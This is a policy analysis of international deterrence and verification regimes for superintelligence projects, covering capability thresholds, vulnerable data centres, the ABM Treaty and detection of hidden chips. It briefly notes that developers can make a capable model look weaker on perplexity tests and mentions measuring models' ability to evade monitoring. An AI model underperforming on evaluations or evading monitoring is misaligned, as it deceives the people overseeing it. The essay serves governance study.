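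Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, may by itself have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history.

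A regime could keep lowering its compute limits, but within a few years they would cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better algorithms as well. They think states could enforce this, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But research leaves inspectors much less to check than a data centre does, and the compute limits would remain effective only while the research ban held.

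The draft's thresholds were designed for a halt and would not work as a trigger for sabotage. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A state that promised to attack any project above that threshold would have to attack every leading developer at once or admit it was bluffing. It would need to set a threshold above current practice, and even that would become less useful as algorithmic progress let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

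A training limit also does little about the recursion in the original example, because running 10,000 copies of a finished model is not training, however much compute it uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once an AI can substantially automate AI development, states will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point may be close, which makes a training limit a weaker safeguard now than it would have been in 2023.

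### Perplexity and other measures of capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed another approach on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity as the yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, and a lower score means better predictions.

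Companies usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing such numbers helps competitors see where OpenAI stands. Governments would have the same worry about sharing them with a rival state.

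Perplexity has an advantage over other tests of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. This partly answers MIRI's objection that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it exists.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, nevertheless thinks the measure has serious drawbacks as a limit, including that it is easy to game. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, explains that a developer can shift the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Developers normally want their models to look good on tests, but under a limit they would want a worse score, and it is much easier to make a capable model look weak than to make a weak one look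 capable.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect all the gains made after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to reward a model for successful answers. This can make the model far more capable without improving its loss. By oaoage's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A limit set between those losses would have blocked the weaker model but allowed the stronger one. Kaplan also expects a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path.

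Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough idea of how quickly a perplexity limit would become less effective. Among models with published weights and the same perplexity, capability rose over time about 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall. If leading companies followed the same pattern, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially if a limit forced them to rely on other ways to improve.

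For rival states, getting access to the models is a bigger obstacle than any of this. Spies and satellites cannot measure a model's perplexity from outside. Kaplan also warns against comparing companies' scores directly, because each company currently tests its models on its own private code. Two governments would need a shared test that neither could see in advance, and they would have to run it on the real model. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in Altman and Brockman's essay, while Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside the companies.

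Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures come closer to what rivals fear, and better algorithms don't make them obsolete. But evaluators can test many of these abilities only once a model exists, and by then its developer may be able to copy or use it. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they grow, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

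### Secrecy and fortification

States could instead treat the fortification of a project as the warning sign. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that even rumours of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance, and recommends formal understandings against fortifying projects. Burying a very large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, so rivals would probably have years to notice. This sign would also stay useful for a long time, because better algorithms do not make a construction site easier to hide.

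Fortification is weak evidence of a project's purpose, because a government that merely fears sabotage would fortify its data centres too. A government planning a recursion might instead run the work in an unfortified commercial data centre that nobody suspects.

Secrecy is better evidence that a project is destabilising once states have agreed on what they must declare. Under MIRI's draft, a large cluster outside a declared site breaks the rules whatever its chips are used for. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would not have to prove a rival's intent, which is usually the hardest thing to establish.

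The candidates compare as follows.

| Possible trigger | What observers measure | Who can observe it | How a state could evade it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | How much AI research proceeds without human direction | Mainly people inside the project | Keep humans as nominal supervisors | The boundary blurs as AI does more of the work |
| Training compute | Total FLOP in a training run | Inspectors with access to code and records | Put more effort into running models than training them | Quickly, as algorithms improve |
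| Cluster size | Combined speed of connected chips | Intelligence services for large sites, inspectors for small ones | Scatter chips across small sites | Quickly, as small clusters become more useful |
| Measured capability | Test results, including perplexity | People with access to the model | Make the model look weaker, or improve what the test misses | Perplexity becomes less informative; other tests need replacing |
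| Secrecy or fortification | Undeclared sites, buried buildings, refused inspections | Satellites, spies and inspectors | Hide the work in an ordinary data centre | Slowly |

### Precise red lines or deliberate ambiguity

Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because they prevent arguments about wording. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A clear limit also reassures a state that complies with it, which makes deterrence easier. In the earlier model, with V at 100, S at 20 and L at −20, rivals needed a 0.67 probability of stopping a bid to deter it. Suppose a vague limit leaves a compliant state with a one-in-five chance of being attacked by mistake, which would also leave it at −20. Complying is then worth only 12 on average, and the required probability rises to 0.73.

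Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a red line can be too vague. A rival would learn almost nothing from a threat to attack any project that reaches "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches humans across most tasks). But they see deliberate ambiguity as useful. They note that courts enforce laws that rely on words such as "reasonable", and they consider tax law, which avoids such words, particularly fragile. A less exact limit discourages a developer from going near it, because the developer can't tell how close is safe, and it can cover a dangerous method that nobody foresaw.

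A dispute over Anthropic's figures suggests how developers might behave close to an exact limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

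If two governments agreed to treat a doubling in the speed of research as grounds for sabotage, they could face a crisis over a difference too small to measure. An exact threshold settles disputes only if states can measure with about the same precision. They can count the chips at a declared site precisely enough, but they cannot yet measure the acceleration of research that well.

Ambiguity about which projects count as destabilising suits a state acting alone better than a managed regime. A single government can decide for itself when a rival has gone too far, but officials who share control of an off-switch would have to agree. If they had not settled in advance what justified using it, they might still be arguing while the project went ahead.

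States could use precise limits for mild responses and broader standards for severe ones. The discovery of an undeclared cluster could automatically lead to an inspection, without anyone having to decide whether superintelligence was being built. Evidence of a recursion would require judgement, and governments could keep that standard broad and discuss new cases as they arose. The developers of a harmless project that crossed a numerical limit could then explain it before any state considered sabotage.

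## Can states keep their AI data centres deliberately vulnerable?

States could probably keep their largest AI data centres vulnerable for a few years, because protecting them is slow and difficult. Keeping them vulnerable only to rivals in the regime would be much harder. By late 2026, attacks in two wars had led governments to plan better-protected data centres for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

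Deliberate vulnerability is a state's choice not to shield its AI infrastructure, so that others can still disable it. A government would normally want to protect an asset worth tens of billions of dollars, but it might leave it exposed if its rival did the same.

The illustrative values used earlier show why. Complying is worth 20 to a state, suffering a mistaken attack −20, and a rival's successful bid for superintelligence −100. Suppose exposing its sites raises the chance of a mistaken attack by 10 percentage points, which lowers the state's expected value by 4. If the rival exposes its sites too, and this makes a successful bid 20 points less likely, that adds 24. A state that exposes its sites alone takes the loss of 4 and may get nothing in return, so each side would want a promise from the other and a way to check it.

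### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union made a bargain of this kind in May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both countries from building a missile defence that covered their whole territory. Each could defend one area around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each area. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional defence. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* notes that the two governments cut the allowance to one area each in 1974.

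The negotiators also tried to close loopholes in these limits. They banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and banned upgrading anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down ballistic missiles. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of a country and face outward, so they would be of little use in defending the interior. Each side promised not to hide anything from the other's national technical means, a state's own tools for watching a rival from outside, such as satellites. A joint commission dealt with complaints. According to the official American summary, every Soviet activity the United States questioned there either stopped or had an acceptable explanation.

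Undefended targets seemed stabilising because a partial defence is most useful to whoever attacks first. A country with 300 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, would make little difference to an attack with 2,000 warheads. But if it struck first and left its enemy with only 200, its interceptors could stop the entire retaliation. An enemy that foresaw this would build more missiles, or might fire early in a crisis. The treaty's preamble therefore describes limits on defences as a way to curb the race in offensive weapons.

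The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* dates the formal American withdrawal to 13 June 2002. In the White House's *President Discusses National Missile Defense* (2001), Bush said the greatest threats to both countries now came from terrorists and rogue states, and that the treaty kept America from developing defences against them. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. Limiting missile defences to keep the United States vulnerable to Russia also left it vulnerable to everyone else.

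### How far the analogy goes

Several of the treaty's methods would suit data centres. It banned even the groundwork for a nationwide defence, and an AI agreement could likewise ban large excavations, even before any chips were installed. The promise not to hide from satellites would apply almost unchanged. Withdrawal would also be less sudden than it sounds, because a data centre would still be just as exposed the day after its government left the agreement.

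The analogy is weaker on the purpose of leaving sites vulnerable, since MAIM allows for actual sabotage in peacetime. That gives owners a stronger motive to protect their data centres. Private companies also own many of these sites and use them for ordinary business, whereas missile interceptors have no commercial use.

Bush's problem with third parties would also arise immediately. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged another in Bahrain. In October Ukrainian drones knocked out three in Russia belonging to the internet company Yandex. Data centres are hard to defend because they are big and cannot move, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. A data centre left vulnerable to one great power is therefore also vulnerable to many weaker attackers.

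### What it would cost to go underground

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends understandings between states against fortifying AI data centres. The difficulty of building underground would help enforce them. An underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and, by the paper's estimate, push total spending to several hundred billion dollars.

The estimate of time may be too high. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Three to five times two years would be six to ten years. Larry Hall, who owns an American bunker company, estimated much less extra time in Jones (2026), *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. He said an underground data centre would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three above ground. But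 he has an interest in selling bunkers, and most of his clients want something smaller than an average data centre. His figure probably understates the time needed for a leading AI site, which produces far more heat.

The cost estimate is plausible only for a very large site, and most of the money would go on chips, most of which the owner would have to buy wherever it built. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Hall says that building underground costs about twice as much. If that doubled everything except the hardware, the total would rise by about a third, to $58 billion per gigawatt. Microsoft's Fairwater, which Epoch expected to cost more than $100 billion, would then cost roughly $130 billion. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports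 an Epoch projection that a single site could soon cost $200 billion above ground, and a site of that size could cost close to the paper's range if it were buried.

Delay is therefore a better safeguard than expense. According to ITPro's article, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubles every nine months. At that rate, it would double four times during three years of digging, and rivals building above ground could have 16 times as much computing power by the time an underground data centre opened. The owner could wait and fill the cavern with the newest chips, but *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that a tenfold expansion underground would be prohibitively difficult.

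Burying a data centre would not hide it either. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, AI chips give off so much heat in so little space that the cooling equipment has to be outdoors, where satellites can see it.

A government that has been bombed may decide that protecting its data centres is worth the delay. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single site in Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials began to consider a network of smaller sites after the attacks, with some buildings underground and the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Officials were also planning air defences. The reporters could not establish how much the changes would add to the cost or the schedule. In Russia, the state telecommunications company has discussed underground data centres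 with a mining firm, according to *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (Slashdot, 2026). *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) describes plans to disguise sites as well. A promise like the one in the 1972 treaty would forbid such disguises.

None of these governments seems to be hiding a bid for superintelligence, which is a problem for MAIM because its proponents want rivals to treat fortification as a warning. An agreement could reduce the problem by permitting defences against drones and small attacks but banning deep burial, much as the 1972 treaty allowed a few interceptors. *Superintelligence Strategy* maintains that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, so modest defences would stop weaker attackers but not a great power. States would need to revisit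 the allowance if defences improved.

### Building far from cities

The easiest part of keeping data centres deliberately vulnerable is building them far from cities. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a typical long answer, so customers would hardly notice if the data centre were a thousand kilometres further away. Companies choose sites mainly for their electricity supply, and they plan to build some of the largest American data centres in the Midwest and the South, where power is easier to get. Some uses, such as self-driving cars, may need a faster connection, but training doesn't.

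States would do well to keep these data centres away from military installations as well as cities, especially installations connected with nuclear weapons. A strike on a data centre beside a base could look like a strike on the base. The first part of the UAE campus, for example, is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the Iran war.

### Open to shutdown but closed to theft

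Keeping data centres vulnerable is harder to reconcile with protecting model weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* says companies should secure the weights against well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders who would release them on principle, but it advises against security tight enough to shut out a superpower. Security that tight could take years of extreme focus, and American companies would lose many of their foreign researchers. The paper says that at most of these companies, more than a tenth of researchers are Chinese nationals.

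This leaves the narrow range of acceptable security that MIRI's researchers identified, which depends on states being much better at hacking than criminals. AI systems that are good at hacking would probably shrink that range, because they could give criminal groups skills that only intelligence agencies have today.

However, a thief needs access to a model's weights to copy them, while an attacker can shut down a data centre without that access. A company could therefore encrypt its weights, limit who may copy them and vet its staff, while leaving its data centre above ground. The weights would then be hard to steal, but a rival state could still destroy the site.

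Destroying a data centre is the option everyone most wants to avoid. Spying and covert interference, the mildest responses on the escalation ladder, often rely on the same weaknesses that let thieves in. A company that fixes those weaknesses deprives its rivals of both their early warning and their mildest responses. If it leaves them open, a rival could copy the model before disabling the site. The rival would then gain from the attack, and the victim would find it hard to see it as self-defence.

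The main protective measures differ in how far they affect each problem.

| Protection | Effect on theft | Effect on a rival state's ability to stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights and strict limits on copying | Large | Small, though spies learn less |
| Staff vetting, guards and fences | Moderate | Small, though covert interference is harder |
| General software security | Large | Removes mild options and leaves violent ones |
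| Defences against drones | None | Small for a great power |
| Deep burial | Small | Large |

States could reasonably encourage encryption and ban burying data centres deep underground. General software security is harder to regulate because the same repair keeps out both thieves and saboteurs, and an inspector could not tell which of them the company meant to stop. A government also could not easily forbid companies to fix known flaws.

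*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls for a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers". A joint off-switch is the obvious candidate, since it could let rivals shut down each other's chips without giving them the model weights. Until states have a working off-switch, better protection against theft will tend to make a crisis more violent.

### How vulnerability could disappear without a breach

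Data centres could become less vulnerable even if states keep every promise not to fortify them, for example if developers spread training over several sites. In its guide to data centres, Epoch AI expected training at a single site to remain the norm until roughly the end of 2027, because the sites under construction would be big enough, though it was far from certain. Connecting distant sites makes a training run less reliable but lets a company use spare electricity wherever it finds some.

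Spreading a project across several sites would quickly weaken deterrence. Suppose a rival has a 0.9 probability of disabling any one site. If a project has five sites but needs only one to carry on, and each attempt is independent, the rival has a 0.59 probability of stopping it. That is below the 0.67 needed for deterrence in the earlier example, so a threat that would deter the project at one site would not deter it at five. This is an extreme case, because losing four sites would badly slow most projects. Still, a company might spread out its sites for purely commercial reasons.

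Projects may also come to need less hardware. If the compute required for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. MIRI's researchers were unsure whether intelligence services could find sites of around that size. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that rivals might get little warning of a dangerous advance that needed only a little further training of an existing model. The first attempt to build superintelligence would probably still use as many chips as its developers could get, so smaller sites would matter more for a second state that wanted to repeat it.

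Small sites are also much easier to bury. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* (2026) reports that two firms are developing AI data centres for the American military that crews can bury quickly with a truck-mounted drilling platform. These are tiny compared with a leading AI project, so the estimate of three to five times the normal building time has little relevance to them.

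On-site power is already common. Epoch AI says OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would run on its own gas generators at first and connect to the grid later. A site with its own electricity is harder to interrupt without attacking it directly, and backup generators could keep it running through a brief power cut. Companies install this equipment because grid power is scarce, so rivals could not fairly treat it as a sign of bad faith. One advantage of on-site power is that a site can be disabled without cutting off electricity to nearby homes.

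Better cyber defence could do the most to make data centres less vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that each side will run out of ways to sabotage the other as it uses them up and the other strengthens its defences. AI that finds and repairs software flaws would hasten this, but attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and nobody knows which side will benefit more. If defenders do, the milder forms of sabotage will stop working even while data centres are still above ground.

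The governments that signed the 1972 treaty agreed to review it every five years. If the compute required fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 over five years, so an AI agreement would need reviews at least once a year. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that states could also dismantle some data centres, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That would lengthen the breakout time, the period between the start of a violation and the point at which nobody can stop it, but it is a much larger sacrifice than leaving a data centre unprotected.

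### Civilians who depend on the same buildings

The attacks of 2026 gave some idea of how leaving data centres exposed could harm civilians. After the strikes on Yandex, Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that two of the sites hosted both everyday cloud services and AI. A government that disabled such a site to stop an AI project would also disrupt services for people unconnected to the project, including those living far away.

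In September 2026 Amazon concluded that it could not restore data held only at two of its damaged sites in the Gulf, but most of its customers there had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that keeping copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. States could therefore protect many civilian services while leaving the buildings exposed, because copies of civilian data would not help an AI project survive.

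This works less well for services that run on AI. A hospital that relies on a large model needs chips to run it as well as a copy of the file, and a reserve of chips big enough for a whole country's AI services could also be used to continue a dangerous project. States could require companies to run their largest training projects at separate sites from public services. Companies would then need to buy more chips, because they would find it harder to switch them between training and serving customers as demand changed.

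Owners would also want compensation for the risk. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that insurance for data centres in the Gulf has become more expensive, and doubts that any cloud company there can reasonably promise customers that the disruption won't recur. A government that asked a company to leave a $100 billion site exposed for strategic stability would probably have to insure it.

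## How could rivals find AI projects that were not declared?

Rivals could probably find a secret data centre with 100,000 chips, and they would have a fair chance of finding one with 10,000. They could not rule out smaller sites, or a large one that a government had taken great trouble to disguise. Sites that escaped detection could undermine any agreement that relied on inspecting declared ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a way to monitor chips inside declared sites. It treats hidden data centres as a separate and more basic problem, which its author expects to be solved more by politics than by technology.

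A secret AI project leaves evidence in its buildings, electricity use and chip purchases, and its staff know about it. Rivals can look for some of this evidence with national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted communications. To find the rest, they need help from the country they suspect or from someone inside it.

### How large a hidden site would have to be

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations (FLOP) a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If a training run uses 40 percent of that speed, each chip contributes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, and 100,000 chips finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around it, they draw 140 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*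 (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives about 150.

| Chips at the site | Power | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 8 years | 79 years |

These times would halve if the developer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform twice as fast. But 10²⁶ FLOP is probably too low for a leading model now. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that the largest runs in September 2024 used that much and thought 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030.

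A single site with 1,000 chips is no immediate threat, because it would take too long to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses the formula T = 1/(h + s + i) for the longest training run worth starting, where h, s and i are the continuous yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. A longer run would lose to one that started later with better chips and methods. At today's rates T is about four and a half months, and finishing 10²⁶ FLOP in that time would take about 21,000 chips drawing 30 megawatts.

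Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, chips and algorithms would improve more slowly, and Parshall puts T, the length of the training run, at about two years. The same run would then need only 3,900 chips and 5.5 megawatts. If the halt worked, smaller hidden sites would be worth looking for, because a cheat could train for longer on fewer chips.

Better algorithms also reduce the size of the site a hidden project needs. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a project starting two years from now could use 1,000 chips to train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in under 11 months. If a ban on research slowed that rate to a factor of 1.5 a year, the same project would take three and a half years. Such a project would still be far behind the leaders in an open race, but it could catch up with them under a halt.

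Newer chips do more computation with the same power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Together with threefold algorithmic progress a year, this would cut the power needed for the 29-day run from 140 megawatts to about 6 in two years. However, a secret project would need the newer chips to benefit from their efficiency, and control over chip production would keep it from getting them.

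### Buildings and heat

Satellites are the main way to search a country without its permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is trying to hide them. An automated classifier they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none below. Large sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need an array of cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

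Outsiders can learn a good deal without secret sources. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI has used satellite images, building permits and other local legal documents to locate sites that house about 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips. The share is low partly because Epoch looks only for the largest sites. Building permits would be less useful for finding undeclared projects, because few governments would publish one for a data centre they wanted to hide.

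A search is much less certain to succeed if a government hides the project. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they do not rule it out. A government could put the chips inside a mountain, but it would still have to bring in power and get rid of heat, which infrared images might reveal. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, roughly estimates that 10,000 chips running on diesel generators would need one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would need 20. A nuclear reactor would avoid these deliveries, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce enough electricity for a site of 100,000 chips.

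Teague and colleagues consider the sea a less likely hiding place than underground sites or disguised industrial buildings. They doubt that thermal images would reveal an underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water, but building one would be conspicuous. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Large training runs also need constant repairs. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and even reseating a loose connector would be difficult on the seabed.

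### Electricity records

A developer could avoid large buildings by training one model across many small sites. Each site keeps a full copy of the model, trains it separately for a while and then exchanges updates with the others. Parshall finds that this adds little to the total compute needed unless the sites are very small and short of memory or bandwidth.

Even small sites use a lot of electricity for their size. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, about as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less at night, so such a site would stand out if it had its own meter. Electricity companies already find loads like this. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. BC Hydro compared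 the power entering local lines with the amount recorded on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

A more careful developer would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or office that used at least five times as much power as the chips. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips this way. That is too many to search, but inspectors only need to find one site with chips. If k of N possible sites contain hidden chips, visiting N(1 − 0.05^(1/k)) sites at random gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, provided they always notice the chips when they visit. They could spread these visits over the two years of a secret run.

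| Secret training run | Hidden 16-chip sites needed | Random inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch because there are fewer hidden sites for inspectors to come across. If algorithms improved threefold each year, then in a little over two years a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁶ today, and catching it would require about nine times as many inspections.

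Even a 95 percent chance of detection deters a state only if its rivals can then stop the project. Finding one of 131 sites might do little to stop it unless that site led inspectors to the others.

Parshall assumes that the electricity records are genuine and leaves out sites with their own generators. That suits a government policing its own companies, but not one investigating a rival that owns the power stations, runs the grid and could edit the records. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters on the local lines and the right to visit the buildings those lines supply. They would have fewer places to check if they were looking for large AI sites. Only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide 20,000 H100s within a fifth of their consumption, and all are in well-documented industries such as steel and oil refining.

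### Counting chips

States could try to account for every chip instead of looking for buildings. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising things to verify. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. So inspectors at a few factories could record most new chips before anyone could hide them.

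Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect that further work would trace most of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times the number in the large site above. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is.

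The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more hopeful. It estimates that the American and Chinese governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips under its plan for a joint regime, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The group expects that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage. But China had roughly 1.9 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and 1.5 percent of those would be about 28,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half months. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration, and any error in it would carry over into every later count.

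Smuggling makes China's first declaration particularly hard to check. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined an estimate based on chips that left legitimate supply chains with one based on the market for smuggled chips inside China. Earlier estimates for similar periods were somewhat lower but overlapped with this one.

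The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch thinks that 10 to 80 percent of diverted compute may have been. The publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China.

Epoch notes that selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, where dozens of dealers trade them, so the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted to. An agreement might offer an amnesty for any that China declared. The United States would still have to judge the declaration against an estimate whose upper and lower ends differ by 1.3 million H100 equivalents.

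Chips made in China add a smaller but growing uncertainty. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Because these chips leave no foreign sales record, rivals would have to infer their number from factory equipment, memory supplies and spying until China admitted inspectors to its factories. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from its own factories and legal imports by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the total an unanswered question and compares two ways of estimating it, adding up every source of chips and working backwards from the compute that Chinese models need. A large gap between the two estimates could suggest a hidden stock, though for now poor data would be the more likely cause.

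Legal sales also add to a country's stock of chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, say that the American decision to sell H200 chips to China helps Chinese companies make up their shortage of compute in the short term. But legal sales leave better records, so a chip that Nvidia sells openly to a known customer is preferable for verification to one that arrives through a front company.

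### Registries and location checks

Belfield proposes a registry that would track every advanced chip after it leaves the factory by giving it a unique identity and recording each change of owner. Auditors would check a random sample. Such audits would have revealed some problems early. For example, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch cites, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

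Random audits can detect large diversions by checking only a few hundred chips. If 1 percent of a country's registered chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that the owner couldn't produce. But they would need to check that nobody had brought in a chip from another site for the visit or copied a chip's identity. They would also need to see the remains of chips reported as scrapped, because a country with two million chips could otherwise set aside 20,000 a year by falsely reporting 1 percent as scrapped.

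Chips could also report their own location, so inspectors would not have to visit every site. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. This is a form of attestation, cryptographic proof from a device about itself. Anyone who extracted the key could use another device near the server to fake the answer while the chip was elsewhere. A secret project could also disconnect its chips, so inspectors would mainly learn which chips had gone missing and would have to look for them by other means.

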